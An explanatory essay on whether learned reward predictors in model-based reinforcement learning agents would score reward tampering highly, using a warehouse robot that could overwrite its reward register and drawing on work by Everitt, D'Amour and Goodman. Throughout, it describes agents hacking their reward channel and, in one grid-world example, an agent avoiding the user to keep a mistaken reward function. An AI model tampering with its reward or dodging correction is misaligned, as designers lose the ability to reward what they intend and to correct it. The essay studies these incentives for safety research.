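# How a learned reward predictor scores reward tampering it has never seen

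## The planner, the reward head and the tampering it has never seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical reward. Its developers decide what to reward, such as scoring points in a video game, winning a match or delivering a parcel. A mechanism then turns each of these events into a number. An agent that can interfere with this mechanism could get the reward without the event happening, which researchers call reward tampering.

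A model-based agent simulates the results of actions it has not taken and scores them with a reward predictor learned from past data. Its candidate plans can therefore include tampering before it has ever tampered with anything. If the past data contain no tampering, they also contain no examples of the reward that follows it. The predictor will still output a number, because a neural network returns an output for every input. People who have thought about the problem disagree about whether that number will tend to be high, tend to be low or depend on luck.

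### How a model-based agent chooses an action

The agent first compresses sensor data, such as camera frames and joint angles, into a *latent state*, an internal vector or code that represents the situation. A learned *world model* takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the next latent state. By feeding each prediction back in with another action, the agent can simulate a whole sequence of actions without moving. Two more learned functions score the sequence. The *reward head* maps a latent state and an action to a predicted reward for that step. The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come after a given state, so the agent doesn't have to simulate every future step. The *planner* searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted return.

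Write $z_0$ for the present latent state, $a_h$ for the action at simulated step $h$, $d$ for the world model, $\hat r$ for the reward head, $\hat V$ for the value head, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A plan of $H$ steps then has the score

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) \;=\; \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r(z_h,a_h)\;+\;\gamma^H\,\hat V(z_H), \qquad z_{h+1}=d(z_h,a_h).$$

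The real world enters this formula only through $z_0$. Everything after that comes from functions that the agent has learned.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent that controls simulated robots and follows this recipe almost exactly, though its value head also takes an action as input. The planner draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, runs each one through the world model, scores it, and shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored well. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The agent then carries out only the first action and plans again from its new state.

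The reward head gets its shape from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that records what the agent saw, what it did and what reward arrived. Training draws stretches of experience from the buffer and adjusts the head until its outputs match the logged rewards:

$$\min_{\hat r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r)\sim \text{buffer}}\big[\,\ell\big(\hat r(z,a),\,r\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is the latent state for the observation $s$ and $\ell$ penalises the mismatch. This is regression, although Hansen and colleagues carry it out as classification over a range of reward values. The symbol to watch is $r$, which stands for whatever number came down the wire.

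*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and Atari that uses a different search but the same kind of score. MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, running 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation extends one path through the tree, adds up the predicted rewards along it and adds a value estimate at the end. The reward predictor is again trained to predict the rewards that the agent observed.

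DreamerV3 fits the description less neatly. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train a separate network, the actor, on simulated trajectories with a horizon of 16 steps. In use, the actor picks its actions without lookahead. The search happens during training, when each update pushes the actor towards actions with a high predicted return, so for Dreamer "planner" has to mean the training of the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy can improve on simulated rewards and values without querying the real environment at every update. The question about tampering still applies, because predicted reward still steers behaviour towards futures that the agent has not experienced.

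Newer systems keep this arrangement. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft purely from recorded data, without playing the game. It is an especially clean case because an agent trained this way can't try something odd during training and see what reward it actually brings. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, which extends TD-MPC2 to hundreds of tasks with one shared world model. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) describes a reward head that learns from both latent states simulated by the world model and states encoded directly from observations. This gives the head practice on simulated inputs, but the simulations are of things that did happen, and the target is still the reward that the agent received.

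### A robot, a shelf and a register

Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward when a box is on a shelf. A camera points at the shelf. A program decides whether the camera's image shows a box on the shelf, then writes 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't to a register, a small memory cell on a nearby computer. The learning software copies the register's value into the replay buffer as the reward for that step. The camera, the program, the register and the copying step together make up the *reward channel*.

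*Tampering* is an intervention by the agent on the reward channel that changes the number without the rewarded event occurring. In this example, the robot goes to the computer and types a command that halts the program and puts a number of the robot's choosing in the register. An *ordinary plan* seeks reward without tampering.

Three features are enough to describe the situations that matter:

| Situation | $t$: box on shelf | $g$: register value | $m$: robot wrote the register | In the training data? |
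|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Shelf empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Robot writes 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Robot writes 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | no |

Every logged transition has $t = g$ and $m = 0$, so the two tampering rows lie outside the *training support*, the set of situations the data cover. A learned function's output on such inputs is called *extrapolation*.

The example assumes that the latent state carries all three features and that the world model correctly predicts that typing the command leads to $m = 1$ and $g = 100$. This may not hold. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require MuZero's hidden state to match the true state of the environment. It only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, and a feature that equals zero throughout training helps with none of those. DreamerV3 also trains its latent state to reconstruct the sensor inputs,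 which makes it more likely to represent $m$, provided that some sensor shows it. If the world model cannot represent tampering, the planner cannot seek it out, and how the reward head would score it hardly matters.

The tampered state must also be encoded differently from success. Suppose the robot hangs a photograph of a full shelf in front of the only camera, and its encoder, which works from the same picture, returns the latent state of a full shelf. The reward head will output about 1, as it does for any full shelf, and this is not in dispute. The dispute is about the case where the latent state clearly contains $m = 1$, so the head receives an input unlike any it was trained on.

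### What "correct extrapolation" could mean

It is tempting to ask whether the reward head will extrapolate *correctly* to the tampered state. Correctly by what standard? Three quantities agree at every step of training:

- the intended reward, which is what the designers would want to pay for the state;
- the output of the original reward function, which is what the camera program, as it stood before any tampering, would compute from the state;
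- the register's reading, which is what the learning software would log.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) has notation that distinguishes these. The reward in state $S_t$ is $R(S_t;\Theta)$, where $\Theta$ holds the parameters of the reward function. The intended reward uses the intended parameters, $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The observed reward uses the parameters in force at time $t$, $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. An agent planning at an earlier time $k$ could judge the state by the parameters in force at $k$, $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$. Overwriting the register counts as a change to $\Theta_t$, because the paper's notion of tampering with a reward function covers the function's output as well as its code.

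After the robot writes 100 to the register, the reading no longer matches the reward the designers would give or the reward the original program would have computed. Those two rewards are still equal, since the shelf is empty and both would be 0. They would differ if, on the way to the computer, the robot left the box on a trolley that happened to stand between the camera and the shelf, so that the box seemed to be in place from the camera's angle. The designers would then give 0, the original program would compute 1, and the register would hold 100.

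A reward head that outputs 0 for this state matches the designers' intention. One that outputs 1 reproduces the camera program, including its blind spot. One that outputs 100 correctly predicts the log entry. The regression loss applies this last standard, since the target would be 100 if the tampered transition ever entered the replay buffer. A claim that better reward prediction makes tampering more or less attractive therefore needs to state which standard it uses, because two people can agree on what a network will output and still disagree about whether it generalised well.

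### Judging the future by the present reward function

A learned reward head looks a lot like a well-known design that makes the agent indifferent to what the register will hold.

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into reward-function tampering and input tampering. In reward-function tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the implemented reward function, meaning its code, its output or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the function receives without changing the function itself. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. The robot at the keyboard commits reward-function tampering. Parking the trolley in the camera's line of sight is input tampering if the robot does it to get the reward.

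They analyse a remedy for tampering with the reward function, *current-reward-function optimization*, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent at time $k$ predicts future states and judges all of them by the reward function in force at time $k$. It maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. In the robot example, the planner simulates a future with an empty shelf and 100 in the register. The camera program as it exists today scores that future 0, so the 100 never enters the sum.

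The change looks minor in the pseudo-code. A standard agent adds up the future *rewards* that its model predicts, whereas a current-function agent's model predicts future *states*, and the agent computes the rewards from them itself.

A small grid world shows how much the behaviour can differ. The user wants diamonds in a goal area. One tile holds the reward for a diamond and another holds the reward for a rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its tile. At the start the values are wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects them. An optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything. A current-function agent does not touch the tiles for gain, but what it gathers depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a change of reward function would change its own later actions, it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken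 function and gathers rocks. If its planning ignores that effect, it does not avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The result also assumes, among other things, that the reward for a simulated state does not depend on what the reward function will have become by then. It covers only tampering with the function, so the trolley would still fool the camera program.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues extend the idea to learned reward functions. People train a reward model with feedback, and a model-based agent can consult that model during its search. They write that an agent that plans this way has no incentive to change its reward function or to manipulate the register that holds the reward signal. The agent can use the model in planning "provided that the reward model is accurate off-policy", which means accurate on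 states that the agent has never visited. They also observe that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution, and they say it is unclear what a principled solution would be. It is therefore uncertain whether a reward model would be accurate on the first tampered state it scores.

The robot's planner scores simulated states with the learned reward head as it is now. It does not simulate a future in which tampered logs have retrained the head and then score states with the retrained version. A plan therefore gets no extra score for making the head predict higher rewards later, which removes one possible motive for tampering. One could easily conclude from this that model-based agents already do current-reward-function optimization and will leave the register alone.

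The step fails because the reward head is not the camera program. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language companion to the research, say that their design gives the agent query access to the reward function: the agent can put a hypothetical state to the real function and get the real answer. The robot has a substitute that regression has fitted to old register readings. Consider two such substitutes,

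$$\hat r_{\text{shelf}} = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat r_{\text{register}} = g.$$

The shelf head and the register head both match every logged reward. In the tampered state, where the register holds 100, the shelf head outputs 0 and the register head outputs 100. Both are current functions, and neither changes while the planner runs. An agent with the shelf head behaves like a current-function agent, but an agent with the register head behaves like the standard agent, which predicts the rewards it will receive. The register head's output depends on the part of the reward channel that tampering alters, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. The two agents use the same planning code and differ only in the function they learned. Which function an agent learns depends on the *inductive bias* of the training method, meaning whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit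 the data equally well.

The experiment in Everitt and colleagues' post does not decide between these two heads. In a grid world of rocks and diamonds, the standard agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward and kept tampering, while the current-function agent did not tamper. But the standard agent learned this by tampering and receiving the reward, so its training data included tampering. The current-function agent had no learned reward head to extrapolate with. It used one value function for rocks and one for diamonds, and the current reward description determined which of them it maximised. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if a trained model can predict the effect of tampering, the agent can learn that tampering raises its reward. This is much less obvious for an agent with no experience of tampering than for one with some.

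### High, low and arbitrary

A planner compares plans, so a predicted reward of 0.4 matters only relative to the scores of the alternatives. Here, a tampering plan's score is *high* if it exceeds the score of the best ordinary plan from the same starting state over the same horizon, and *low* if it falls below it. Both scores include the value estimate at the end of the horizon. A low score can still be positive. For example, a head that outputs 0.9 at every tampered step scores tampering low if it outputs 1 at each of those steps for some ordinary plan.

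*Arbitrary* describes the training method, not a single network, since any particular reward head ranks the two plans one way or the other. The ranking is arbitrary if heads that fit the logged rewards equally well rank the plans differently, for example because their training began from different random weights. Nobody could then have predicted a head's ranking from the data and the method.

Because the score is a sum over time, a tampering plan can score highest even if the reward head never predicts a high reward at any single step. Suppose a worker clears the shelf after each delivery and each delivery takes the robot ten steps. Over a horizon of 20 steps, ignoring discounting and the value head, the best ordinary plan earns 1 at step 10 and 1 at step 20, for a total of 2. Reaching the keyboard and typing the command takes five steps. The register then keeps its number without further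 action, so the robot spends the remaining 15 steps in the tampered state. The tampering plan wins if the reward head outputs more than 2/15, or about 0.13, at each of those steps. An output of 0.5, which might be read as uncertainty between success and failure, gives a total of 7.5 and wins, while an output of 0.1, the average reward per step when the robot does its job, gives 1.5 and loses.

The value head can matter even more than this suggests. Hafner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.997 with a horizon of 16 steps. If reward is constant, those 16 steps make up only about 5 percent of the discounted total, and the value head has to estimate the other 95 percent. A steady 0.2 per step in the tampered state adds up to a discounted total of about 67, compared with about 33 for honest deliveries at 0.1 per step.

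Whether the value head would output anything like 67 depends on the system. DreamerV3 trains its value head partly on simulated trajectories, so if some of them pass through the tampered state, the value head will gradually learn to reflect whatever the reward head outputs there. TD-MPC2 builds its value head's targets from logged transitions. If the log contains no tampering, that value head also has to extrapolate to the tampered state, and its error there may not resemble the reward head's.

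## What the training data leave undecided

The shelf head and the register head both reproduce the robot's log, but in the tampered state one outputs 0 and the other 100. For any head that fits the logged rewards, and any number, another head fits those rewards equally well and outputs that number in the tampered state. This is an example of *underdetermination*, where many functions fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. The score a planner gives to tampering also depends on how training chooses among the heads that fit, so underdetermination alone doesn't show that the score is arbitrary.

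### A proof in two lines

Let $x$ stand for a latent state together with an action, and let $x^*$ be a tampered input that appears nowhere in the log. Given a head $\hat r$ and a number $v$, define

$$\hat r'(x)=\begin{cases} v & \text{if } x=x^*,\\ \hat r(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The training loss depends only on a head's outputs at logged inputs. The two heads give the same output at every logged input, so they have the same loss.

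The same trick works on all 15 tampered steps of the robot's plan at once, so some heads that fit the training data perfectly rank tampering above deliveries and others rank it below. Developers usually check a model on *held-out data*, which are collected in the same way but not used in training. That check cannot distinguish these heads either if the held-out data contain no tampering.

A function with a special value at one point looks like a cheat, so suppose the developers allow only heads that are linear in the three features of the running example:

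$$\hat r = b + w_t\,t + w_g\,g + w_m\,m.$$

The empty-shelf rows force $b=0$, and the delivery rows force $w_t+w_g=1$. Since $m$ is 0 in every logged row, the log does not constrain $w_m$. After the robot writes 100, the head outputs $100w_g+w_m$, which can therefore be any number.

Under this restriction, the outputs for writing 1 and for writing 100 can still be any two numbers, but together they determine the output for writing 50, which lies about halfway between them. The developers could also remove $m$ from the head and keep the other two weights between 0 and 1. The output for writing 100 would then be $100w_g$, which can be anything from 0 to 100. The shelf head and the register head are at opposite ends of that range.

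Restricting the class of models may not be enough, even when the class contains exactly the true one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulate an epidemic using a standard model with two unknown parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the data determine only this difference. Two pairs of parameters that fit the early data equally well predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting guess for $D$ determines which pair the fitting procedure returns.

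The robot's log determines only the sum $w_t+w_g$. More deliveries would not determine $w_t$ and $w_g$ separately, because each one gives the same equation.

### Grue

The proof restates an old idea in new notation. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman summarises David Hume's version as "what has happened imposes no logical restrictions on what will happen". Goodman thought it pointless to keep demanding a guarantee that predictions will come true, because nobody has one. He saw the remaining problem as saying what separates good predictions from bad ones when both fit the evidence, and he invented a colour to show how hard this is.

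According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), an object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that time. Examining more emeralds before then doesn't help decide between them, because each new green emerald is also grue.

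The warehouse gives another example. Let $s$ equal $t$ until the robot writes to the register, and $1-t$ afterwards. So $s$ is 1 if the shelf is full and the register is untouched, or if the shelf is empty and the robot has tampered. The head $\hat r=s$ matches every logged reward. It also outputs 1 at each of the 15 tampered steps, so the tampering plan scores 15 in total, while the best ordinary plan scores 2.

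The feature $s$ may seem contrived because its definition makes an exception for tampering. People objected to grue in the same way because its definition mentions a particular time. Goodman replied that whether a definition has to mention a time depends on the language. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention that time.

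The robot's features have the same symmetry. The feature $t$ equals $s$ when $m=0$ and $1-s$ when $m=1$, so a latent state that stores $s$ and $m$ carries the same information as one that stores $t$ and $m$. If the latent state stores $s$ and $m$, the head that scores tampering high reads only one number, while the shelf head needs an exception for $m=1$.

More observations of the same kind therefore cannot settle the choice between such hypotheses, so something else must. Goodman argued that the choice depends on which *predicates*, or properties, a learner uses to classify cases. He held that people rightly prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have projected far more hypotheses about green things than about grue things. In a neural network, a rough counterpart of an entrenched predicate would be a feature that the encoder already computes for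 another purpose, such as predicting the next camera image.

This would probably rule out $s$, but it might not settle the choice between the shelf and the register. If a monitor beside the shelf displays the register's value, the encoder needs both $t$ and $g$ to predict the image. Goodman calls conflicting hypotheses *nonprojectible* in such ties, when both fit the evidence and neither has the better-entrenched predicate.

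### When the observed reward may be false

Grue concerns a case nobody has examined yet. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a more pessimistic result, that an agent may be unable to learn what it should pursue even after visiting every state, including the tampered ones.

The setting has finitely many states and actions, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees only $C_s(\dot R(s))$, where the corruption function $C_s$ can change the reward differently in each state. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment would. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the environments it might face.

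The theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the possible environments include every true reward function and every corruption function. Every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$\text{worst-case regret of }\pi\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\;\text{worst-case regret of }\pi'.$$

So the best learning method anyone could devise can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

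The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both environments and behaves the same way.

Suppose it collects a true total of $G$ over $N$ steps in the original. It must then collect $N-G$ in the mirror. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach in the original, the highest total in the mirror is $N-m$. The agent's two regrets add up to

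$$(M-G)+\big((N-m)-(N-G)\big)=M-m,$$

so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Applying this to the environment with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the bound. In the warehouse, the mirror environment is one where the designers want empty shelves and the reward channel reports everything backwards. Nothing in the log rules it out.

The theorem applies only indirectly to the reward head, because it concerns the true reward, while the head predicts the register's reading. After logging the 100, the robot could learn to predict that reading without knowing whether it reflected anything the designers wanted. The theorem also places no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, which is why Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising.

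They then narrow the possibilities by assuming that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They consider two agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One maximises expected observed reward, and the other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward.

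For some classes of environment that meet all these conditions, both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent that tries to maximize true reward fails too, because it cannot tell which states are corrupt and may settle on a corrupt state whose observed reward looks like the best evidence of value.

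Richer data can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn the reward of one state while in another, for example from stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states, it can learn the true rewards in finite expected time. With more than $2q$ sources, most are accurate, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

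In the warehouse, a supervisor could read a description of the hacked register and the empty shelf, then record a reward of 0. That would fill a missing row of the robot's table without the robot touching the keyboard.

Everitt and colleagues also describe *quantilisation*, a partial solution that needs no extra data. The agent explores, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the other conditions hold, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The guarantee relies on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones.

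### Models that tie on the test set

Many functions fit the training data, but training might still produce the same one every time. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether it produces different ones. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

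The figures can also support the opposite point, because all the copies got much worse and the 2.4-point spread between them is small compared with the 56-point fall in accuracy. Someone who had tested one copy on pixelated images could have guessed most of the others' accuracy to within a few points.

But the copies agreed less about individual images, which matters because a planner scores individual states. On average, two copies gave different labels to 51 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in varied settings and positions, and to about 25 percent of ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

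Similar variation appears in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a language model, using six seeds. The six systems' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training corpus, but by as much as 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The system with the lowest error on the held-out recordings had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so initialisation cannot explain these differences. Training on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the differences between seeds but did not eliminate them.

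Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the system compressed the audio, and measured the gaps in error rate between groups of speakers. Across nine runs, the random seed accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8 percent. For the gap between age groups, the seed accounted for 5 percent and compression for 91 percent. So even with the same training procedure, how much the results on unfamiliar speech depend on the seed can vary widely with what is measured.

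Neither experiment involved rewards or tampering, and both used inputs that resembled the training data in many ways. The results make it plausible that reward heads from different training runs would score a tampered state differently, but they don't show by how much.

### When undecided does not mean arbitrary

The two-line proof applies to honest work as well as to tampering. No two camera frames are exactly alike, so nearly every state the robot meets during honest work is also missing from the log, and a head that fits the log perfectly could output anything there. Yet trained networks often do well on new inputs of a familiar kind, as the ResNet copies did on photographs they had never seen. They could not do so if scores were arbitrary whenever the data failed to determine them. The training method's inductive bias determines the scores that the data leave open, and if it does so in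 the same way each time, those scores are not arbitrary.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce the loss. D'Amour and colleagues note that when a model is linear in its trainable weights, gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the robot's linear head, every run therefore ends at $w_t=w_g=\tfrac12$ and $w_m=0$. After the robot writes 1, the head outputs 0.5 per step, so tampering always scores 7.5 against 2 for honest deliveries, even though the training data are consistent with any score for tampering.

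Random starting weights bring back some variation. Suppose each run draws its starting weights from a bell-shaped distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $m$ is always 0 in the log, training never changes $w_m$ from its random starting value. Training also preserves the starting difference between $w_t$ and $w_g$. The output after writing 1 is then 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1.2\sigma$, and tampering wins if the output exceeds 2/15. Tampering loses in about one run in 700 with $\sigma=0.1$, and in about 38 percent of runs with $\sigma=1$. A small penalty on large weights, a common addition to training, would shrink the remaining effects of the starting weights and bring the output in every run back to nearly 0.5.

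In larger models, a rule for choosing among solutions may not be enough to determine behaviour on shifted inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed networks with a random, fixed first layer and a second layer that uses the smallest weights that fit the training data. Two such networks with different first layers make equally large errors on ordinary inputs, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to hurt one network, can triple its error and leave the other almost unaffected. The same rule selected the second layer in both networks, but the random features it was applied to were different.

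A developer who doesn't know how the encoder scales the register also can't predict the ranking, even when it is the same in every run. Suppose the encoder stores $g/100$ instead of $g$, and gradient descent again starts from zero. The smallest-weight solution now puts nearly all the weight on the shelf. After the robot writes 100, the head outputs about 0.01 per step, compared with 50 under the original encoding. Tampering now scores 0.15, below honest deliveries, in every run.

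The word "arbitrary" can therefore refer to three different claims:

| Claim | What it means for the robot | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical underdetermination | Some head fits the log equally well and ranks the two plans the other way | The two-line proof |
| Variation between runs | Repeating the training with new seeds produces heads that rank the plans differently | Training many heads and comparing their rankings |
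| Ignorance of a fixed bias | Every run gives the same ranking, but nobody knows in advance which one | Agreement among many heads on a ranking that the developers could not predict |

The training method leaves the ranking arbitrary only if the ranking varies between runs, and the proof does not show that it does. Language models that write code offer a loose parallel. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports tests with incomplete task descriptions, which left open what the program should do. When a model wrote ten programs from the same description, all ten behaved equivalently on 50 to 73 percent of the tasks in one set of programming problems, even though the descriptions allowed other behaviour. These tests sampled repeatedly from trained models without retraining them, so they do not measure variation between seeds.

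Developers could measure a reward head's ranking directly by staging the tampered state in an isolated copy of the warehouse and keeping the episode out of the training data. They could then compare the outputs of many heads trained with different seeds. Wide disagreement would support the claim that the ranking is arbitrary. If the heads agreed, that would count against the claim, but it would not show that they had learned what the designers wanted. For example, the linear heads that start from zero all agree on 0.5, and with any of them the planner sends the robot to the keyboard.

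## Which features the reward head reads

Linear heads that start from zero all give tampering a reward of 0.5, half the reward for a delivery, because tampering turns on only one of the two features that a delivery turns on. A delivery turns on the features for a box on the shelf and a 1 in the register, while a robot that writes the 1 itself turns on only the register feature.

This suggests that we can predict how a reward head will score a state it has never seen by finding out which features the head reads, then checking which of them the new state shares with states that earned reward. Tampering should score high if the head reads the register, low if it reads the shelf, and in between if it reads both. Underdetermination allows any score, but this method predicts a particular one, provided that someone can identify the features the head reads, which is easy for a linear head.

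### The linear head, solved

Gradient descent compares the head's output for a logged transition with the logged reward. It then moves each weight in proportion to the error times the value of that weight's feature. With step size $\eta$ and error $e=r-\hat r$, the updates are

$$\Delta w_t=\eta\,e\,t,\qquad \Delta w_g=\eta\,e\,g,\qquad \Delta w_m=\eta\,e\,m.$$

Since $t=g$ in every logged row, $w_t$ and $w_g$ receive identical updates. Both start at zero, so they stay equal and settle at 0.5 each, where they add up to 1. In the tampered state the head outputs $0.5g$, which is 0.5 per step if the robot writes 1 and 50 per step if it writes 100.

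Tampering can outscore a delivery even if the head gives the tampered state only half a delivery's reward, because the register keeps its value and the robot earns that reward at every step. Suppose only one box is waiting, so the best ordinary plan earns 1 over 20 steps, and the robot is already at the keyboard and can write its 1 immediately. Tampering then earns 0.5 at each of the 20 steps, for a total of 10. The delivery would score higher only if the head's output in the tampered state were below 0.05.

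The even split depends on how the encoder happens to store the features. Let the latent state contain $sg$ instead of $g$, where $s$ is a scale factor, and let $v$ be the weight on it. The updates to $v$ are $s$ times as large as the updates to $w_t$, so $v=s\,w_t$ throughout training. That weight also multiplies a feature that is $s$ times as large, so a register value of 1 adds $sv=s^2w_t$ to the output. The two contributions have to add up to 1 for a delivery, which makes the register's share

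$$s\,v=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

Here is what that does to the earlier 20-step plan, in which the robot spends 15 steps in the tampered state and the best ordinary plan earns 2:

| Scale $s$ | Register's share | Total after writing 1 | Total after writing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 750 |
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 150 |

Deliveries outscore tampering in only one case, where $s=1/3$ and the robot writes 1. For deliveries to outscore writing 100, $s$ must be below about 1/27, and the robot could always write a bigger number. Capping the head's output at 1 would remove the advantage of big numbers but leave the "writing 1" column unchanged. Nobody is likely to choose $s$ with tampering in mind, and it may come from, for example, the units in which a sensor reports.

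The same calculation works for any number of features. Let $x$ be the list of feature values that a delivery produces, and suppose an empty shelf leaves them all at zero. Every update adds a multiple of $x$ to the weights, so the final weights are a multiple of $x$ too, and the score of a new state $x'$ is

$$\hat r(x')=\frac{x\cdot x'}{x\cdot x}.$$

This score is the new state's overlap with a delivery, divided by the delivery's overlap with itself. Suppose ten equally scaled features turn on with every delivery and at no other time, such as the gripper opening and the load sensor dropping to zero. If writing 1 to the register turns on one of the ten, it scores 0.1 per step, and tampering loses 1.5 to 2. But if one of the other nine is an indicator light wired to the register, writing 1 turns on two features and scores 0.2 per step, and tampering wins 3 to 2.

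The score for tampering also depends on how closely the resulting state resembles unrewarded states. If the latent state has a separate "shelf empty" feature, and the head has a trainable constant term, training gives that feature a weight of −0.2. Writing 1 then scores 0.4 per step instead of 0.5, which is too small a reduction to prevent tampering.

### Features that stay silent in training

The data never change $w_m$, the weight on $m$, because $m$ is zero in every logged row. The head therefore doesn't learn to score tampering lower for being unlike honest work. With the other two weights at 0.5, $w_m$ would have to start below about −0.37 for a robot that makes deliveries to score higher than one that writes 1.

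A real tampered state would probably turn on many silent features at once, such as a close view of the keyboard, an open command window, and an odd position of the arm. If 100 of them turn on with value 1, and each has a random starting weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 1, so novelty makes the score more arbitrary here and raises it as often as it lowers it. Tampering then loses in about 36 percent of training runs, compared with about one in 8,000 if $m$ is the only silent feature and the shelf and register weights still start at zero.

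The small penalty on large weights, known as *weight decay*, removes most of this randomness. If it shrinks the weights by 0.01 percent at each update, a weight that the training data doesn't affect falls to 37 percent of its starting value after 10,000 updates and to below 1 percent after 50,000. The unfamiliar features therefore end up adding almost nothing. The training data keeps reinforcing the weight on the register feature, so that feature still contributes about half the reward for a delivery.

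### When the network learns its own features

In a deep network the features change during training, so the scale $s$ isn't fixed. A small extension of the example shows why this matters. Give each feature two trainable weights in a row:

$$\hat r=u_t v_t\,t+u_g v_g\,(s\,g),$$

and start all four weights at 0.01. The head can represent exactly the same functions of $t$ and $g$ as before, except that training now has a different effect. The update to $u_g$ is proportional to $v_g$ and the other way round, so a product that is already large grows faster. With $s=1.5$, the ordinary linear head gives the register 69 percent of the credit for a delivery. The two-layer head, trained in very small steps, gives it about 97 percent.

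Depth can therefore turn a modest difference in scale into a head that relies almost entirely on one feature, and smaller starting weights make the imbalance greater. That feature would be the shelf if the scale favoured the shelf. This toy model has only four weights, and a real reward head has many more ways to combine its inputs, but the result gives some reason to doubt that trained heads will give substantial weight to both the shelf and the register.

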